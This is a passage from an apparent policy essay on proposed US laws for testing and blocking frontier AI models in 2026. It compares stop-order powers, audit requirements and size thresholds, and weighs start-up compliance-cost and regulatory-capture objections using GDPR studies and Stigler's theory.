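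Commerce withdrew the controls within weeks. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other promises. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) adds that the company took steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. In a statement included in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

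None of this punished Anthropic for declining a test under the voluntary framework, which did not exist yet on 12 June. But other developers could see that officials had a way to remove a model they disliked. Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" that rested on powers never designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process.

Export controls are also a poor safety tool. They keep a model from foreigners but don't restrict what Americans do with it. A developer with only American staff and verified American customers could have kept a dangerous model running under the same letter.

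Anthropic supported giving the government power to block dangerous releases and wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to the EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The secret framework

Officials spent July negotiating with developers over benchmarks, release timelines and who could use new models in the United States and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

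高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House on 4 August to review the text of the framework. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the companies at the meeting learned the details, and some were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them. Five Democratic senators had written to ask what criteria officials would use to evaluate models. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

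A government may have good reason to keep a hacking test secret, since a published test would be easier to train for. Secret terms of participation are harder to defend, because outsiders who cannot read them cannot tell whether a company declined them or whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

A company that refused the testing would therefore face no legal penalty, but could still face pressure. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved each partner's access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

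If officials already fear a model, they could probably act against its developer by sending another export control letter or excluding it from government contracts, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic. The developer could sue, but it might lose months of sales before a judge ruled. If a model is untested and has given officials no particular cause for alarm, they would have little to put in a letter, and a developer that declined the 30-day window might well face no further action.

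### A bill that punishes refusal

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make the testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power would have to take part before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that did not take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day in violation.

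Officials would need to prove only that the developer had not taken part in the tests, not that the model was dangerous. The ban would last until the developer agreed to the tests. A developer could contest a fine in court, but it would have little to argue if it had openly refused.

The bill is much weaker against a developer that cooperates. It requires developers to take part in the tests before release but not to pass them, so a bad result alone would not keep a model off the market. Officials would at least know about the danger, and could ask Congress for more power or use any other law that applied.

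On 15 September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). It is unclear whether their bill was the AI bill that the Senate blocked on 29 September.

### A bill that punishes danger

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (section 8). A developer's refusal to follow recommended safety practices would not be enough to trigger this emergency power.

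That is a high threshold. The risk must be foreseeable, material, and either present or impending. It must be a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three listed kinds: the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

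The Secretary would have to set out the facts and main reasons in writing. If the department had published methods for measuring the risk, it would have to apply them first and attach the results. The Secretary would also have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. Each order must state what would get it lifted and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or to the period when particular safeguards are missing. An order could make an outside security check a condition of release, but only after a finding of imminent danger.

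Under PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, an order would take effect when the developer received it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only with a new finding. The developer would get an expedited hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over a full provisional order, and violators could also face up to ten years in prison.

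Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would make another directive like June's harder to justify. Officials might still keep using export controls by arguing that foreign espionage is a separate ground.

Refusal carries separate, lighter penalties elsewhere in the bill. A large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. The very largest would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, this organisation would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate, not just whether the company follows them. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model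 could pass with more risk than a less useful one.

A developer that refused either check could be fined up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order requiring the developer to comply. An injunction may matter more than the fine to a rich company, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for disobeying it until the company complies.

The bill is much weaker when a developer hires a verifier and then declines its advice. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must then send the government a report that includes the opinion. The developer could be fined for not reporting, but the bill does not clearly penalise it for doing too little. Bullock found the same gap in the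 draft that preceded the bill and asked for a clear power to enforce the advice.

If the verifier finds that the shortfall poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. When a safeguard is inadequate but the risk is not imminent and catastrophic, the developer mainly has to explain itself. This resembles the draft duty to explain described earlier, except that an expert assesses the explanation.

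The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from building or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This is the closest thing to a licence in the bill, but it has little to do with safety, because the statement covers matters such as the developer's owners and contact details. The fine for operating without one would be $10,000 a day. The bill was pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

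### Three newer proposals

By December 2026 Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act but lacked Obernolte's formal support. There were also two rival proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

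The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organisations.

The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before an advanced model is released. It also relies on independent verification organisations for the checking. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that the law should require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

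The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note a serious delay. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

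Hashim and colleagues do not cover how long a stop order under these proposals could last, how much proof it would require, what the penalty for defying it would be, or how a developer could appeal. Those details will determine how the power works in practice. For instance, an approval rule with no deadline for the regulator would let an official block a model by never answering. Even a developer that had done everything asked of it could lose months, with no decision to appeal.

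### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill's threshold for blocking a model is nearly the same as the July FRONTIER Act's. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

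Anthropic's draft differs mainly in leaving the decision to a federal court. The Commerce Department could not itself order a model stopped. It would have to petition the court and prove its own case, separately from anything an outside evaluator had found. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects objections to the draft bill's rules on blocking a model. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk,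 so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

The draft requires outside evaluation, but evaluators would vouch for their own qualifications, and the government could never set standards for them. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The July FRONTIER Act has the same payment rule for its annual audits, but it has an important advantage over the draft because the largest developers' verifiers would need a licence, which the government could revoke.

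Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than FRONTIER's.

If a model is helping someone prepare an attack, the Commerce Department should not have to win a court case before it can act. Anthropic's draft would require it to do so, though the company's wish for a judge is understandable after its year with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Courts can issue urgent orders within days, but they would first need to understand technical evidence that the developer's lawyers would dispute. FRONTIER lets the government act first and then requires it to prove its case quickly.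 A legislature that distrusted the Secretary could shorten the provisional order to a week or two and require a court's consent for anything longer.

### A declined audit and no known danger

Suppose one of the largest developers openly refuses to hire an outside auditor. Its newest model has been on sale for three months without an incident, and the developer's own tests have found nothing alarming. It has another model almost ready. The table shows what each proposal would let the government do.

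| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides | Effect of declining the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The developer not taking part in federal tests | Nobody, because the ban is automatic | None, if the developer takes the federal tests |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Daily fines and a possible injunction, but no stop order |
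| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | Commerce Department | Probably no block |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | Commerce Department | Probably no release for the next model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An unacceptably dangerous model | Commerce Secretary | Probably no block if government evaluators can do their tests |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Federal court | A breach of the evaluation requirement, but no block |

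Under the July FRONTIER Act, this developer would need both an annual auditor and a licensed verifier, and refusing both could cost it up to $2 million a day, or $730 million in a year. The refusal still would not give the Secretary grounds to stop the model, because a missing audit is not evidence of an imminent catastrophe. An order based on nothing else would probably fail at the hearing. An injunction obtained by the Attorney General would be more useful, because it could force the developer to have the audit while customers went on using the model.

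The developer could not avoid those fines just by offering a different safety measure, since the bill has no general exception for equivalent alternatives. The bill defines an auditor broadly for the annual check, so a research group with relevant experience and no financial ties to the company might qualify. This could give the developer an alternative to hiring an accounting firm.

Probably only the MONITOR Act would block a release because of the refusal itself. If approval depends on an independent verifier's work, a developer without a verifier would have nothing to submit. The rule might not affect its current model, but it could not sell the next one. In the earlier example, a few weeks' head start is worth €200 million, so being blocked would cost the developer far more than most fines. The loss would be the same whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so a mistaken recommendation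 would do the most damage under this bill.

The SAFE AI Act would make a private audit less important because the government would do its own testing. In the first 18 months, however, the government's main power would be to issue emergency orders, and nothing about this model would justify one. If the developer later tried to keep the evaluators out, it would struggle to show that its next model met the federal standards.

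"No known danger" can also mean that nobody independent has looked for one. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are weakest here because their stop powers depend on evidence that a developer can help keep hidden by refusing testing. The MONITOR Act avoids this problem but gives officials more power to delay harmless models. A legislature could take a middle course and hold back a new model only if its developer refuses testing. The hold would end when the developer took the test or an independent panel accepted its alternative. It would also end if officials had the model for 30 days, the longest period in the June order, and found nothing that justified a stop order.

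## The start-up objection: compliance costs and market entry

A start-up may be unable to afford an auditor or the staff to write a safety framework. A penalty that is minor for a large developer could keep a smaller company out of the market. Founders and investors have used this argument against most of the well-known AI safety bills since 2024, including some that would have exempted nearly all start-ups.

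### What founders and investors argue

Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 were delighted that the White House wanted the industry to police itself, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some said the hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose head advises Trump on technology, organised one of the week's investment events. This is weak evidence about compliance costs, because the speaker quoted from that event was excited about the military budget.

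A week later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the scope of Anthropic's draft bill, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or basic calculations, as a frontier model. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

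Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument about California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the law made some allowance for start-ups, but thought that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze start-ups out and entrench the biggest firms. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, had organised a letter against an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in June 2024. More than 100 start-ups signed it.

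Complaints about complicated rules come from large companies as well as small ones. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies asked the EU to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. They included the founder of the French model developer Mistral AI and the chief executives of Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML.

Put at its strongest, the objection has five steps:

1. Much of the cost of following a recommended practice is fixed, so a small company pays nearly as much as a large one.
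2. A fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's money.
3. Large companies therefore gain an advantage over smaller rivals.
4. Large companies know this, and promote practices that they already follow and their rivals cannot afford.
5. Fewer companies enter the market, so the public gets fewer new products and ideas.

A penalty for declining makes all of this worse, because a start-up can ignore an expensive recommendation only if ignoring it is free.

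### What safety rules cost

There are almost no good estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules. The best-known figures concern a different part of the EU's AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues, mostly at the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

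These costs are largely fixed, so they weigh more heavily on small firms. The higher figure for set-up costs is a third of annual sales for a company that sells €1 million, but 0.03% for one that sells €1 billion. The American defence department's estimates of security certification costs follow the same pattern.

Estimates also vary with who makes them. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies, used the Commission's study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay about €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Researchers who worked on the Commission's study objected that this treated the worst case as typical, since many companies already have a quality system and most AI is not high-risk. The Commission, which was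 proposing the law, also had an interest in a low figure.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several AI models how long a company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law. Their estimates for the first year ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours. At $200 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $600,000. The method is hard to trust, but Rinehart is a critic of such laws, so he is unlikely to have understated the burden.

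$600,000 is a lot for an ordinary start-up but very little for a company that trains frontier models. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all apply from 10²⁶ training operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, before salaries, data or failed experiments. The $600,000 would add 0.4% to that cost.

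An outside audit would cost more than paperwork, but the market is too new for anyone to know the usual price. A shortage of auditors could hurt a small developer more than the auditors' fees. Suppose a young laboratory spends $3 million a month and has enough money for a year. If it must wait two months for an auditor before releasing its first product, it spends $6 million, a sixth of its money, while it waits. A large developer might lose far more revenue from the same delay, but its survival would not be threatened. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting a small developer release its product if no qualified auditor is available within, say, 30 days.

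The free-market think tank Reason Foundation argued in *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* that SB 1047's fines could devastate start-ups. The version it criticised set them at 10% of the cost of training a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. But a fine set this way is lower for a model that cost less to train. A company that spent $5 million on training would risk $500,000 for a first violation, whereas the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million could take 15% of a small company's yearly turnover. Reason's objection to allowing orders to delete a model is stronger, since a start-up with only one model could lose its whole business.

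### What Europe's privacy law did to young companies

Critics often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, as evidence that regulation drives out start-ups. Economists have studied the law closely, and three papers are especially relevant.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. This comparison removes trends that affect both places, such as a worldwide boom in technology shares. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. A later version reports larger effects on newer companies and on those that relied on data.

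The data covered only the first few months after the law began, so some investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison with America could also overstate Europe's loss if money moved across the Atlantic. If each starts with $100 million and investors move $10 million from Europe to America, Europe has lost 10%, but the gap between the two is 20% of what each started with.

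In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined entry and exit among 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

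Many of the apps that left had few users, so their exit was a smaller loss than it sounds. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can reliably predict which ones will become popular, so losing half of all launches means losing some future successes. However, nearly every app in a worldwide store could have European users, so the study has no group of unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the store at the time could therefore explain part of the result. The estimate also excludes the benefits of privacy, so it can't show whether the law was worth having.

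*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines whether large companies gained from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. It tracks the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the change.

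This is the best evidence that a costly rule can help large companies. But the overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, although they lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Google and Facebook could also have gained without having lower compliance costs than their rivals, because worried website owners preferred to keep a familiar supplier.

The GDPR is nevertheless a poor guide to a law about frontier models. It applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, while most frontier AI duties apply to a handful of companies that have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up with one developer, no revenue and a scheduling app has to comply with the GDPR from its first day, but would have no duties under SB 53.

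The privacy law also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps sold or relied on for advertising income. An audit does not affect a developer's source of income unless it finds something that delays or prevents a release. So the departure of a third of apps from the Play Store does not show how many AI laboratories would close because of an audit rule.

A frontier law could still discourage investors before it applied to anyone, because they invest in the hope that a small company will become a large one. That effect would be hard to detect. A study like the one on venture capital would have to identify the very few start-ups that plan to train frontier models, then separate the law's effect from the unusual amounts of money investors are putting into AI for other reasons.

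### Which companies the thresholds include

The main answer to the start-up objection is to exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

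| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | The same | More than $50 million over 36 months |
| AI spending for the heavier duties | No test | No test | At least $1 billion over 36 months |
| Further tier | None | None | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

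A company falls into a higher tier of the FRONTIER Act only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. The tests also count affiliates, so a small laboratory controlled by a large technology company cannot avoid a higher tier by keeping separate accounts.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties at each tier. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers in the middle and top tiers must also have a safety framework and an annual audit. Only the top tier, which probably has about five companies, must use a licensed verifier.

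The next table applies these tests to six imaginary companies. New York uses the same two thresholds as California, so it would sort the companies the same way.

| Company | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App start-up using another company's model | $5 million | $3 million | Outside | Outside |
| Start-up training its own model with 10²⁵ operations | $20 million | $100 million | Outside | Outside |
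| Laboratory above the computing line, with no sales | None | $2 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Fast-growing laboratory above the line | $100 million | $3 billion | Basic duties | Framework and audit |
| Large retailer that trains one model above the line | $40 billion | $500 million | Heavier duties | Basic duties |
| Leading AI developer above the line | $20 billion | $40 billion | Heavier duties | All duties, including a verifier |

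Neither law covers the start-ups most people have in mind, such as a company selling a legal assistant built on Claude. A company that adapts an existing model is probably not covered either, unless it does an enormous amount of training itself. Franklin's description of the FRONTIER Act is therefore broadly fair, although the Act's basic duties apply regardless of revenue and could cover a very well-funded company with 30 employees.

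A laboratory without sales would have a reasonable complaint about fines, because the fine for a late report could leave it with no money. California's penalty clause applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. But the FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day also apply to breaches of the basic duties, and Trahan's summary mentions no lower maximum for small developers. Congress could fix this by setting a lower maximum for the basic tier.

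Spending is a better test than revenue of whether a developer can afford an audit. If an audit costs $2 million a year, a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, with about $17 million in annual revenue, would spend 12% of its revenue on it. But the same company must have spent about $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add only 0.6% to that. The revenue test mainly spares laboratories that have raised billions and not yet sold anything, which is hard to justify when the concern is what their models can do.

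The predecessor of the FRONTIER Act made this problem worse. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the predecessor's duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York moved in the same direction when its legislature replaced a test based on a developer's spending on computing power with one based on revenue.

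*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft bill meant to spare small businesses, uses spending alone to decide which developers must publish a safety framework. The threshold is $1 billion spent on AI research over 36 months, which would include the laboratory without sales but not the retailer. The draft would also require any developer of a language model designed mainly for children to publish a description of how the model should behave, whatever the company's size. Companies that adapt someone else's model count as developers, so two people making a homework chatbot could be covered. That may be right for a product aimed at children, but it burdens the small companies the draft was meant to protect.

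### Thresholds that stay still

Sacks's warning depends on the word "eventually". At the same chip and price as before, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which plenty of start-ups can raise. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, the cost would fall to about $2.3 million after five years. A bill that relied on this threshold alone would indeed cover many small companies. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 also had a revenue or spending test, and keeping one in the final bill would exempt most of them.

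Reason Foundation made the same point about SB 1047. The bill's early text also covered models with capabilities similar to those above its computing threshold, and Reason expected ordinary computers to reach that level eventually. The legislature later replaced this wording with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is safer for start-ups, but not permanently, because at the same rate of decline a $140 million training run would cost about $23 million in five years.

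Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary for AI Security must review the thresholds at least every two years. The text published by the US House of Representatives lets that official raise them but not lower them, which is good protection for start-ups. A growing company also gets time to prepare, because its framework and first audit are due 90 days after it enters the middle tier or a year after the law passes, whichever is later.

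However, a compute threshold that can only rise is a mistake for safety. Better training methods can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations, and a rich developer that stayed just below 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations under any of the three laws. Officials need to be able to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper and lower it as training becomes more efficient. A spending test would keep a lower threshold from covering ordinary start-ups.

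California's approach is slower. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### Costs that reach exempt companies

An exempt start-up may still pay for the rules indirectly. Most AI start-ups buy access to a large developer's model, and that developer could add its compliance costs to the price. The increase would probably be small. Suppose a developer with $14 billion in annual revenue spends $50 million a year on audits and frameworks and passes all of it on to customers. Prices would rise by about 0.36%, so a start-up that pays $1 million a year for access would pay about $3,600 more.

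Losing access to a new model would hurt a start-up far more than compliance costs. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and every other customer had to wait. A start-up competing with one of those partners could lose clients during the weeks it spent waiting, even if no law applied to it. Officials who approve early access should therefore include some small companies or keep the early-access period short.

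Developers may also use contracts to pass obligations on to their customers. A model developer that must prevent misuse might require its customers to check users' identities, keep records or accept responsibility for damage. A bank can handle such terms more easily than a company of five people. A regulator could discourage the worst of these terms by specifying which duties a developer may not transfer.

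Large buyers can extend a recommended practice much further than legislators intended, because a size threshold in a law does not bind private buyers. Once the leading developers have annual audits, a hospital or insurer may ask every AI supplier for an audit certificate because its purchasing staff use the same form for all of them. Websites in the study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg similarly dropped smaller suppliers.

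Courts could also make it harder for start-ups to enter the market if they judged small developers by what large ones do, although a small developer's lower risk and higher relative cost should count in its favour. Legislators could state that being exempt from a practice is not evidence of negligence, and agencies could publish a shorter set of checks for small suppliers. If several buyers accepted the same certificate, a start-up would only have to pay for it once.

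Different state laws add to the burden on a company that sells nationwide. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI rules, arguing that a patchwork of them could stifle the industry. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the three newer federal proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Differences among frontier laws matter mainly to companies above the thresholds. Start-ups have more reason to worry about state rules on how businesses use AI, which often apply to companies of every size.

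### Stigler and the purchase of regulation

A respectable theory supports the suspicion that large developers want regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out newcomers, weaken substitutes for its products or help it fix prices. Companies organise and lobby because each has a lot to gain from such favours, while each member of the public loses only a little and has few reasons to follow the details.

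Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where long rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways. The limits were supposed to protect roads and drivers, but they also varied with the strength of the interests on each side.

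Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might support a rule that raises its own costs. It can profit if the rule lets prices rise by more than its costs do, or if the rule weakens its competitors enough. Oliver Williamson gave an earlier example in 1968, when he argued that operators of large, mechanised American coal mines had a reason to accept high wages across the industry, because smaller mines employed more workers per tonne and so their costs rose more.

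Suppose an audit rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A small rival that makes only $3 million in profit would close. If a large developer takes over the rival's $30 million in sales and keeps half as profit, it ends up $10 million better off after paying for its own audit. But if the law exempts the small rival, the large developer pays $5 million and gains nothing. Thresholds that exempt small developers therefore remove most of a large developer's reason to support an audit rule to drive out start-ups, though it still has reason to support one to hurt a rival that is also above the threshold.

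### Which developers backed the rules

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before, and its existing safety framework made the law cheaper for it to follow. But most of the largest developers have spent more effort resisting binding safety rules than promoting them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments and Elon Musk backed it. OpenAI also opposed SB 53 at first, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

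Political donations also fit the theory poorly. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed strict state AI laws. It then campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. If strict rules mainly benefited the largest developers, Brockman would have had little reason to join a start-up investor in fighting them. Andreessen Horowitz also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, however, so it does not represent only small companies. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

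None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure, and a company can believe in a rule that also helps it. Its leaked draft bill is a good test of its motives because it details what the company asked for. The draft's low threshold of 10²⁵ operations could have burdened smaller laboratories, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. But other provisions would have made compliance easier for Anthropic, such as letting outside evaluators vouch for their own qualifications. Hashim thought the draft read as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns.

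Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some measures the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Mowshowitz's argument is better, since legislators short of time often start from whatever text they have.

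The draft suggests that capture is at least as likely to produce weak rules as strict ones. Stigler's theory allows for both, because an industry facing public anger may accept a mild law to avoid a harsher one. Safety campaigners are worried about weak rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders in September to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Start-up investors and safety campaigners both distrust rules written by large developers, but they disagree about whether those rules will be too strict or too lenient.

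The White House accord, which Meta drafted, looks much more like the lenient kind, and a well-funded rival could easily meet its terms. The risk to start-ups would grow if a government attached a penalty and let the signatories set the details. They might accept only the kind of audit they already buy, which could be far too large for a developer with a single model. Letting developers offer an equivalent alternative reduces this risk, because a small company could propose a cheaper check that works equally well.

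A shortage of auditors could become a barrier to entry. Salop and Scheffman noted that a large company can hurt its rivals by buying up something they all need. Few firms can competently examine a frontier model, so if the six signatories book most of the qualified auditors for the year, a laboratory that crosses the threshold in June may find nobody available. This could happen even if the large developers did not intend it. A regulator that penalises unaudited developers should therefore postpone the penalty for a newcomer that can show it tried to hire an auditor and could not find one.

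## The free-market objection: uncertain knowledge, market discipline and foreign rivals

Exempting small companies removes most of the start-up objection, but free-market critics have three other objections that would apply even if audits cost nothing. They argue that regulators do not know which safety practices work, that customers and investors already punish careless developers, and that foreign rivals gain whatever domestic developers lose.

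### What a regulator cannot know

The theory behind the first argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's essay against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is late. It is scattered among millions of people, and planners cannot easily collect it as statistics. Prices let those people coordinate anyway. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

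Applied to AI, the argument is that the people who know most about a model's weaknesses are those working on it, and that what they know changes with every new version. A regulator that chooses one practice and penalises developers for declining it will therefore often choose a poor one. It will also have trouble discovering its mistake, because if every developer uses the same practice, there is nothing to compare it with. American nuclear safety had this problem because every plant owner joined the same inspection body at about the same time.

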